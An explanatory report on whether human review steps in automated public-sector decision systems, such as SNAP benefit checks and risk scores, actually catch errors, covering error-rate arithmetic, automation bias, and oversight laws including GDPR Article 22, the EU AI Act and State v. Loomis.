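# Human-in-the-loop safeguards in automated decision systems: whether they catch errors, and whether that can be known before full deployment

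## What a human review step is and how its success is measured

An automated decision system is software that either decides cases about people or produces a score, recommendation or summary that an official uses to decide. Public bodies use such systems for benefit claims, calls about children at risk, bail decisions and identity checks. Many of these systems are used on the condition that a person looks at their output, and the law sometimes requires this. This safeguard is commonly called the "human in the loop". The review step is the point at which the person must check an output and can accept it, change it or escalate it to someone else. The reviewer is the person who does this, such as a caseworker, a judge or a border officer.

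Human review is worth having if reviewers catch more errors than they create. Whether they do is an empirical question, as is whether anyone can find out before an agency deploys the system for everyone. Answering either question requires a way to count these errors, and following a single benefit claim through the process is enough to develop one.

### The route of a claim

A household in the United States applies for help with food under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which the states administer. It reports its income, its rent and who lives there, and sends in pay stubs and bills. A caseworker, or in some states a software bot, enters the details in an eligibility system, which produces a preliminary determination of whether the household is eligible and for how much. Some states then add what *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026)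 describes as preauthorization review, in which an experienced staff member checks the case before any money goes out and returns it to the caseworker if something is wrong. The household then gets its decision, which it can appeal.

Mistakes can enter at almost any step in this process. A caseworker may mistype a wage, a program may miscalculate a deduction, or an applicant may not mention a second job. USDA (2026), the federal department in charge of SNAP, put the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62% of benefit dollars, counting both overpayments and underpayments. People cause many of these errors.

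A person can be placed at four points in an automated decision process. In the loosest arrangement, an official receives the system's output as advice. For example, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a tool that suggests a matching medical profile for a claim to Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work. An agent then reviews the case and decides on the award. The decision is formally the agent's alone, but Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* reports that the department acknowledged in its own risk assessment that the agent's decision could mean less if agents simply accept the suggestion.

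When a person must approve each output, they come in later in the process. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, 2025) describes a bot in Georgia that fills in certain renewal applications and flags mismatches with data already in the eligibility system. A state worker then reviews every case, starting from the file the bot filled in, and renews the benefit.

Checking only flagged cases saves much of that labour. In Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico, software processes a household's periodic report by itself when nothing has changed, and a worker sees the report only if it is incomplete or shows a change. DWP uses the same approach against fraud. A model scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people of working age, and sends the riskiest to an employee who approves or declines them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances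 Model* (2025) describes this as a safeguard under which a person always decides, but it also mentions requests that go through automatically, so a person makes the refusals but not every approval. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) analyses a general version in which people review cases that score between two cut-offs. Its mathematics assumes that the reviewer is never wrong, so it leaves open whether human review catches errors.

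Finally, a person may review a decision only after it is made, and only if the claimant asks. Universal Credit decisions carry appeal rights, but *You reap what you code* (2023), from the UK charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), found design choices in the online account that keep claimants from understanding the decisions and using those rights. Review on request is also less likely to catch overpayments than underpayments, because few people appeal against a payment that is too large.

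Reviewers at the same point in a process can have different powers. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use a distinction from the theory of computation to separate three kinds of human involvement. Under "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the process run or stop it. In an "endpoint action", the person answers one substantive question from the software, and that answer is the result. In "involved interaction", the person and the software can go back and forth any number of times. In their route-planner example, a driver who can only accept or reject one route is monitoring, while a driver who picks from several is taking an endpoint action. The difference is substantial for a benefit claim, because a reviewer who can only stop a wrong refusal cannot award the payment.

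*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "human oversight" more broadly still, to include developers who watch thousands of outputs for drift and then retrain the system. The review step is the case-by-case part of that oversight.

### Knowing that an output is wrong

A system error is an output that differs from the reference answer, which is the right decision as established independently of both the system and the reviewer. If the system produces only a score, the flag or recommendation that the office derives from the score is compared with the reference answer instead, because a 70% risk score for a family is not wrong merely because nothing bad happened in that family.

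SNAP has an unusually good reference answer for judging whether a payment was correct. Chohlas-Wood explains that state officials draw a random sample of households each month, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information about their circumstances to work out what each payment should have been. A payment counts as an error if it differs from that amount by more than a set tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal 2024. Few agencies could afford to audit every case this way.

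Even an inquiry this thorough is a measurement and has its own errors. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, makes this point about software that reads invoices and bank statements. Two annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake, but also because the evidence is ambiguous, the coding scheme is unclear or the document contradicts itself. Lonkar recommends that evaluators record such items as ambiguous instead of inventing a single right value, which seems sensible for benefit claims too.

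DWP counts a referral from its fraud model as correct when the employee who reviewed it declined the payment. With no independent answer to compare against, this measure can never count the reviewer as wrong. As precautions, the department mixes randomly chosen control cases into the queue and does not tell the employee that a model made the referral. It also finds the model about three times as effective as random selection at identifying risky requests. This is all evidence about the model, so how often the employees judge correctly remains unknown.

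### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output, or its failure to raise an alert, despite available evidence that it is wrong. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka divides it into omission and commission errors. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, as when a benefits caseworker approves an overpayment that the system did not flag. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's instruction without checking other information, or despite what that information plainly shows, as when a caseworker signs a wrong refusal even though a pay stub in the file contradicts it.

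In Skitka's experiment, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events. Some students had a monitoring aid as well as their gauges, and the others had only the gauges. The aid failed to flag six events that needed a response. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. Students with the aid still got more of the 100 events right overall, 88.67 against 83.68, so an aid can improve overall accuracy while making people less vigilant when it fails.

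The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to discount a system's output even when it is more accurate than the person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people forecast real outcomes, such as how well business-school applicants would later do. Participants first saw the forecasts of a statistical model, a human, both or neither, and then chose whether the model or the human would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Participants were choosing a forecaster for a whole series of cases, so a reviewer who accepts or rejects one output at a time may behave differently, though the distrust is unlikely to vanish.

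Automation bias, by definition, requires that evidence of the error was available, so a missed error alone does not prove it. If an applicant never disclosed a job, even the most alert reviewer may find no sign of it in the file.

### What can happen to one output

Lonkar asks evaluators to distinguish four results of a review: an error the reviewer corrects, an error the reviewer accepts, a correct output the reviewer needlessly changes, and an unresolved case the reviewer escalates. A fifth result, a correct output the reviewer leaves alone, completes the list.

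| | The output was wrong | The output was right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | Error accepted | Right decision stands |
| Reviewer changes it | Error corrected | Right output wrongly changed |
| Reviewer escalates it | Open until someone else decides | Open, at the price of a delay |

The table fits yes-or-no decisions best. When the decision is an amount of money, a reviewer can notice that the figure is wrong and replace it with another wrong figure. These cases should be counted with the accepted errors.

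Three rates describe how reviewers change a system's outputs. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The wrongful override rate is the share of its right outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones. The override rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers change. An escalated case counts toward the first two rates only once it has a final decision, and should be listed separately until then.

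The catch rate is the number of errors reviewers catch divided by all the system's errors, including those in cases no reviewer saw. Including unseen cases matters a good deal when staff check only flagged cases. Chohlas-Wood simulates AI flags on SNAP files and assumes that 80% of the errors visible in a file produce a flag and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they look at. The resulting catch rate is 64% for visible errors and zero for income the applicant never reported. In the simulation, Massachusetts runs out of errors that the flags can detect before its error rate falls below 6%, the level at which federal penalties begin.

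An agency's override rate is weak evidence of accuracy, though it is tempting to use because the agency can compute it from its own logs without a reference answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same criticism of experiments that report how often people agree with an AI system or switch to its answer. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, all of which measured more than that, 13 measured over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and only eight measured under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

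Raees and Papangelis also explain why it helps to know what people thought before they saw the advice. The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Someone who decides correctly despite wrong advice may have had the right answer from the start, or may have switched to it after seeing the advice. Most of the 22 experiments recorded a first judgement, but a review step that shows the system's output from the start does not.

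### When review reduces errors

Suppose a system gets a share p of its cases wrong, reviewers have a catch rate c and a wrongful override rate f, and every case is a yes-or-no decision that a reviewer sees. Without review, the share of wrong decisions is p. With review, two groups of wrong decisions remain: the errors that reviewers missed, p × (1 − c), and the right outputs that they spoiled, (1 − p) × f. The total is smaller than p only if

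p × c > (1 − p) × f.

In words, reviewers must correct more errors than they introduce. Solving for p puts the break-even point at f / (c + f).

Take 10,000 cases, with reviewers who catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 2% of right outputs. Both figures sound respectable.

| System error rate | Errors without review | Errors corrected | Right outputs wrongly changed | Errors after review | Override rate |
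|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 | 2.6% |

At a system error rate of 5%, review removes a net 110 errors. At 1%, the same reviewers more than double the number of wrong decisions, because they have 9,900 right outputs to spoil and only 100 wrong ones to fix. The break-even error rate is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%. This calculation holds c and f constant as p changes, but with real reviewers they may change too.

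It also shows why the override rate is a weak measure. At a 5% system error rate, reviewers with a catch rate of 10% and a wrongful override rate of 4.6% would also change 4.9% of outputs, but they would leave about 890 errors instead of 390.

A high catch rate is not enough either. The 2026 paper *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats checking as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. It says that a test that scores only the errors caught "rewards suspicion". Discernment is measured by d′ = z(c) − z(f), where c is the catch rate, f is the wrongful override rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the reviewers in the example, d′ is about 2.3. If they became more suspicious but no more discerning, and their catch rate rose to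 80%, their wrongful override rate would rise to about 7.1%. At a system error rate of 5%, there would be nearly 780 errors after review, compared with 500 without it.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found a similar result with language models as the reviewers. A model reviewing its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not significantly improve. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but was the only one that significantly improved accuracy. The self-reviewing model did limited damage mainly because the revision step left 15 of the 18 wrongly rejected answers unchanged. In SNAP, where the reviewer sends a doubtful case back to the caseworker, an objection can also leave the decision unchanged. The rates should therefore be calculated from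 the final decisions, not the reviewer's objections.

Counting errors treats them all as equal, but they may not be equally harmful. A wrong refusal can leave a family short of food, while a wrong payment costs public money that the state may recover. If correcting an error has benefit a and a wrongful override does harm b, the condition becomes p × c × a > (1 − p) × f × b. In the example, when p is 1%, review would still be worthwhile if each corrected error mattered more than 3.3 times as much as each wrongful override. When p is 5%, review would stop being worthwhile if each wrongful override mattered more than about 1.6 times as much as each corrected error.

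Review also takes time. Lonkar derives a rule that accounts for this: review is worthwhile only if the system error rate exceeds the error rate left after review plus the cost of one review divided by the loss from one error. If review is free, the rule reduces to the break-even condition. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example with seeded errors, which are known mistakes that an experimenter plants to see whether a reviewer notices them. A full check takes 27 minutes and an escaped error wastes ten hours, so checking everything saves time only above an error rate of 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer in that example was an AI model that missed nothing whenever it checked. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a wrongful override rate of 2% would need about 91 reviews to reduce the number of errors by one at a system error rate of 5%. At ten minutes per review, the time Chohlas-Wood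 allows for checking one part of a SNAP file, that is about 15 hours of work.

All of these calculations compare the system plus a reviewer with the system alone. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" only when the combination also outperforms the person working alone.

### The stages at which c and f can be measured

Agencies usually introduce a new system in stages. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service has "Go Live" requirements for moving a new SNAP eligibility system from acceptance testing to a pilot and then to rollout, and Lonkar proposes a similar staged release. Names vary between agencies, but most practice fits four stages. In a laboratory test, people review prepared cases for which the researchers already have reference answers, and no real claim depends on the result. In a shadow run, the system processes real cases, but its outputs do not affect decisions. In a limited live test,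 the outputs affect decisions, but only for a restricted share of cases, offices or staff. In full deployment, ordinary staff routinely use the system on the whole intended caseload.

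## The case that human review protects people

Governments adopt automated decision systems because software can predict more accurately and consistently than officials, and they add human review because officials can do things that software cannot. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) describes the resulting laws as an attempt to get the best of both worlds. He concludes that the attempt fails because, in his reading, most of the evidence shows that people oversee algorithms badly. But he also sets out the lawmakers' reasons, which are stronger than his conclusion might suggest.

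### What a person can add

Reviewers often have information that the system lacks. A caseworker can phone an applicant about a pay stub that looks odd, while software has only the data entered into it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the staff who screen calls about children at risk see a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. They also know what the caller said. Green reports that the county's Department of Human Services stresses supervisors' full discretion over these decisions and expects few harmful effects because workers are willing to use that discretion. A 2020 evaluation found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

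Human review can protect people even if reviewers miss most of the system's errors. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 benefit decisions are wrong, and that half of those errors come from facts that never reached the system. If reviewers correct 60% of these 250 errors and none of the others, they catch 150 errors, or 30% of the total. Review still reduces the number of errors as long as reviewers wrongly change fewer than 150 of the 9,500 correct decisions, or about 1.6%. That seems achievable if they step in only when they have learned facts that the system lacked. The main weakness of this argument is that reviewers may not be able to tell which cases those are.

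A second argument is that rules fit unusual cases badly. The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for judges, police officers, teachers and social workers, who must follow rules to treat everyone alike but also respond to each person's circumstances. A rule helps with equal treatment, but it fails the person whose situation its author did not foresee. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, recommends that a welfare system, for example, hand a case to a person when income records conflict or a claimant cannot document hardship. Discretion also lets in bias and arbitrary treatment, which is one reason governments wanted algorithms. Supporters of review are counting on officials to use their discretion mostly where the rules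 fit badly.

Review also gives the affected person someone who can answer for the decision. A German court case shows what happens otherwise. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but it kept the inputs and their weights as a trade secret and said its business partners made the actual decisions. The lender didn't have that information, so it could not explain the score either. An official who can see the file and change the result gives the applicant, or a judge, someone to question. This works only if the official really has that control, because otherwise the official merely takes the blame for the software.

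Some supporters also believe that officials owe personal attention to anyone facing a serious decision, however accurate the software is. Green cites the philosophical argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context, and research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. He does not conclude that people have a general right to a human decision, and he thinks such a right may be inadvisable.

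These arguments depend to different degrees on how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers miss most of the errors they had the information to correct, the arguments from information and from unusual cases become much weaker. The argument that officials owe people their attention could still hold, because an applicant may value a real hearing even when it doesn't change the decision. But an official who approves 200 refusals an hour has not given anyone a real hearing, so even a supporter who cares only about respect has reason to ask what reviewers actually do.

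### Three kinds of legal duty

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or advise human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by their central principle. Twenty, all laws or proposed laws, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and many of these are modelled on the EU's data protection rules. Those in Argentina and Kenya prohibit such decisions by default, while those in Brazil and Uganda allow them but give the affected person protections. Twelve of the twenty explicitly include a right to have a person intervene afterwards. This approach requires the least of reviewers, since on a literal reading almost any human involvement makes a decision no longer "solely" automated.

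Fourteen documents emphasise human discretion, ten of them about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. In these fields, the makers and users of a tool often answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the decision. Northpointe, the developer of the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending, acknowledged that its scores can be wrong and wanted staff to override them where appropriate. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing on the condition that judges remain free to decide how much weight to give them.

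The remaining seven documents require human input to be "meaningful", so that the "solely" rule can't be avoided by having someone sign whatever the system produces. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, for instance, warned that a decision does not escape the rule just because a person has "rubber-stamped" it. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three elements in them. Reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the output. An agency can arrange for authority and training in advance, but it has to watch reviewers work to establish whether they weigh the evidence.

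### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known law of the "solely" kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a benefit would. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own "suitable measures", which Article 22 does not list. Recital 71 in the regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation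 but is not binding, includes human intervention among the safeguards for every case.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR for the first time. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender decided. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, highlights the Court's reasoning that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court worried that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22 by calling the score a preparatory step, according to the extracts in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will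 Reverberate Across Sectors*. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that the Court read the article as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know it exists.

After this ruling, a bank employee's signature on the refusal does not keep the score outside Article 22. The ruling's implications are less clear for a public agency that both produces a score and decides on it. The Court was considering a three-party situation in which the applicant could not get an explanation from either company. That problem need not arise within a single agency, though the temptation to add a token signature is just as great.

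Article 22 of the GDPR does not require any evidence that reviewers catch errors. Recital 71 asks organisations to use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors, but this concerns how they profile people, not how well someone checks the result. The SCHUFA test comes a little closer to requiring such evidence, because deciding whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score involves looking at how its staff behave. The natural evidence is how often staff override the score, although a low rate may only mean that the score is almost always right.

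### The UK and Canada

The UK has since moved away from the EU's general prohibition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, but not those that use sensitive data, such as health records, unless an exception applies. As safeguards, Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions made this way and to enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

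For many decisions, this moves review from before the decision to after it, and makes it depend on a request. People who do not understand a decision are unlikely to ask for review, a problem CPAG found with Universal Credit. The new law defines its threshold more carefully than the old one. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, and could use that power to set a standard of evidence. But Article 22C itself requires only that people can obtain an intervention, so an organisation can comply without knowing how often its reviewers correct a wrong decision.

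Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sets requirements according to the impact of the decision. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, a decision with a likely high or very high impact "cannot be made without having specific human intervention points", and a person must make the final decision. The directive also requires departments to test their data and models for unintended bias before launch and to monitor outcomes afterwards. Monitoring could reveal errors that reviewers miss, so the directive comes closer than Article 22C to checking whether human review works. But it does not require departments to measure reviewers' performance separately, so a department that finds bad outcomes may not learn whether its software or its staff caused them.

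### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act contains the most detailed oversight duties of any of these laws. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including software that assesses eligibility for public benefits. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 is mainly addressed to providers. Its first paragraph requires them to design a system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The third requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry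 out, or both.

The fourth paragraph turns this into five abilities that the system must give the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the last column are not part of the Act.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example from a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that it handles irregular earnings badly |
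| 4(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Seeing a prompt to read the file before accepting |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a high risk score is not a finding of fraud |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Awarding a payment that the system refused |
| 4(e) | Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Halting a batch of letters that look wrong |

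Clause 4(b) names automation bias, which is unusual in a statute. But being aware of the bias may not be enough to prevent it, since awareness did not protect most of the students in Skitka's flight experiment.

The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, but not checking that a traveller matches their passport. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. If each reviewer rejects 60% of false matches and 2% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 84% of the false matches and about 4% of the true ones. In practice, two people comparing the same similar faces will often make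 the same mistake, so the gain from a second reviewer is probably smaller.

Article 26 requires an agency that deploys a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It can organise its staff as it chooses, and the article sets no caseload limit or minimum time per case. Article 27 also requires public bodies, before they first use a system, to assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures in that assessment.

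Of all these laws, the AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence. If people can "effectively" oversee a system, they should be able to catch its errors, and Article 9 requires providers to test a system before sale, including for compliance with the group of requirements that includes Article 14. But Article 14 lists five things the overseer must be able to do, and Article 26 covers who the overseers are and what support they get. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or expressly requires a trial with real reviewers. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) think that compliance checks could range from a simple checklist to an experiment.

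As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that introduces a system in 2027 could run it for about three years before Article 14 applies to it.

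The regulation attributes the delay to missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The regulation also softened a duty that already applies. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The wording of Articles 14 and 26 did not change.

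### The EDPS's conditions for effective oversight

Supporters of review can reply to its failures by pointing out how rarely agencies have given reviewers a fair chance. The EDPS paper, published in September 2025, takes up this point. It offers no legal interpretation, so its recommendations bind nobody, but it is more specific than any of the laws about what a reviewer needs. It adopts four necessary conditions from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues:

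- The system gives the reviewer a means to intervene and override it.
- The reviewer has the information needed to understand and evaluate the output.
- The reviewer has agency, meaning that they can override the system when appropriate.
- The reviewer has "fitting intentions", such as wanting decisions to be fair and to respect people's rights.

A case from Poland shows the difference between the first and third conditions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal authority to change the result. According to the EDPS, however, they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

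The condition about intentions is also largely about management. The paper's example is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that demanded repayment of supposed welfare overpayments. According to the paper, targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices rather than their accuracy. Article 14 has no equivalent condition, and Article 26 covers it only if "support" includes freedom from such targets.

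To help meet the conditions, the EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time for each review, protecting staff who override the system, and including examples of the system's failures in training. Where time allows, reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the output. For critical decisions, the EDPS suggests a second reviewer, who either checks the first reviewer's decision or judges the case without knowing that decision. It also recommends that outside auditors examine how much reviewers depend on the system.

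The four conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a well-trained and well-meaning caseworker with plenty of time may still miss an error. Under the paper's more demanding definitions, oversight is "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions and "effective" only if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes. A review step that introduces more errors than it corrects would fail both definitions, however much authority its reviewers had. The EDPS therefore calls for standard metrics of how well human involvement detects and corrects errors.

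Airport security already has a tool that could measure how often human reviewers catch threats. Threat Image Projection unpredictably inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they noticed. The paper recommends it as a way to keep reviewers alert, and the same records also show what share of the planted threats each screener catches.

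## The case that human review gives false assurance

Green objects to human review on two grounds. Reviewers cannot do the job that policies give them, and policies that assume they can do harm of their own. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Oversight policies let governments use algorithms that are error-prone, biased or too rigid, provided that a person oversees the results.
2. People cannot reliably correct those errors, biases and rigidities.
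3. The policies therefore quiet objections to the algorithms without removing the harm.
4. They also make front-line staff answerable for harms that come mostly from the choices of agency leaders and vendors.

Green's argument depends mainly on the claim that people cannot correct automated systems' errors, which he bases on laboratory experiments and studies of judges and police officers at work. In his reading, people accept wrong outputs and also override right ones, so being free to disagree with the system does not help much. He doubts that the other elements of "meaningful" oversight help either. An explanation can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Even people who do not defer to a risk score may start to give risk more weight than other considerations without noticing.

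Green also thinks that if an agency expects staff to override a tool often, it should either stop using the tool or fix it, by making it more accurate or adding any essential factor it ignores. This is too strict as stated, because no redesign can supply facts that a caseworker learns only after the software has run. Green replies that people are bad at combining a tool's advice with other information, so the dispute depends on the evidence about how well they do this.

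### Checking a machine that does the job better

Green's theoretical reason for expecting review to fail comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge noted that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working.

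Bainbridge saw two problems with asking an operator to monitor an automated system. The operator has to know what correct behaviour would look like at each moment, which takes special training or displays. And if the computer decides faster, on more variables and by more precise criteria than a person can, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no good way to decide who is right when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". In addition, even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

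Green extends the argument to predictions about people, and claims that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. This is plausible for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, because nothing in the file can show whether the prediction is right. It is much less plausible for a wage figure in a benefit claim. A caseworker can compare the figure with a pay stub and see that the two differ without being more accurate than the software overall. The caseworker can also put the case aside for an hour, which a plant operator often cannot do.

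Bainbridge still thought people were useful, and suggested that operators practice on simulators and that computers decide by methods and at a pace operators can follow. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response, goes further and treats the variability of human performance as an indispensable asset. A reviewer who makes more mistakes than the system can still improve its decisions if the reviewer's mistakes fall on different cases. Bainbridge's argument is strongest where reviewers have only the system's inputs and no independent way to check them.

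### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system's reputation at the operator's expense.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel, ready to take over. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Volvo's built-in automatic braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Video showed the safety driver looking down shortly before the crash. The local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Elish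 finds the same pattern after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when newspapers blamed the operators. The operators had shut off the emergency pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident.

Some automated systems have no moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that it had delivered nothing. The manufacturer, rather than the technician, got the blame. Elish points out that the technician had no way of knowing about the fault, and that investigators had already traced it by the time the accidents became public.

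This comparison is a problem for oversight laws, because the file access and override authority that reviewers need to catch an error also make it easy to blame them for missing one. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, objects that reviewers are held responsible for decisions without having real power over them, and would hold the executives and engineers who design the process accountable instead. Elish's cases show that blame can be misplaced in this way, but they are a few famous accidents and provide little evidence of how often it happens in a benefits office.

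### State v. Loomis

Green's main example of false comfort is the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk on all three of the tool's scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge cited the scores anyway, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation. Loomis received consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

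Loomis argued that using COMPAS scores in his sentencing violated his right to due process, partly because the developer kept its method secret, so he could not challenge the scores' accuracy. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but set conditions for future use. Judges may consider a score, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It must not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must also carry written warnings, for example that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that some studies raised questions about racial disparities. The court expected judges to use their discretion within these limits.

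The court concluded that the score had carried "little or no weight" in Loomis's case. It relied on a transcript that included other reasons for the sentence, and on the sentencing judge's later statement that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. A judge can sincerely believe this and be wrong, because people often don't notice when advice has influenced them.

Green finds the ruling contradictory, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show a judge a score that is not allowed to change any. The court's position is a little more coherent than this. It allowed judges to use scores as one factor in diverting low-risk offenders from prison and in setting the terms of probation, so a score could tip a close decision without determining it alone. In a concurring opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges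 may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. But neither opinion offers a way for an observer to tell which of the two a judge has done.

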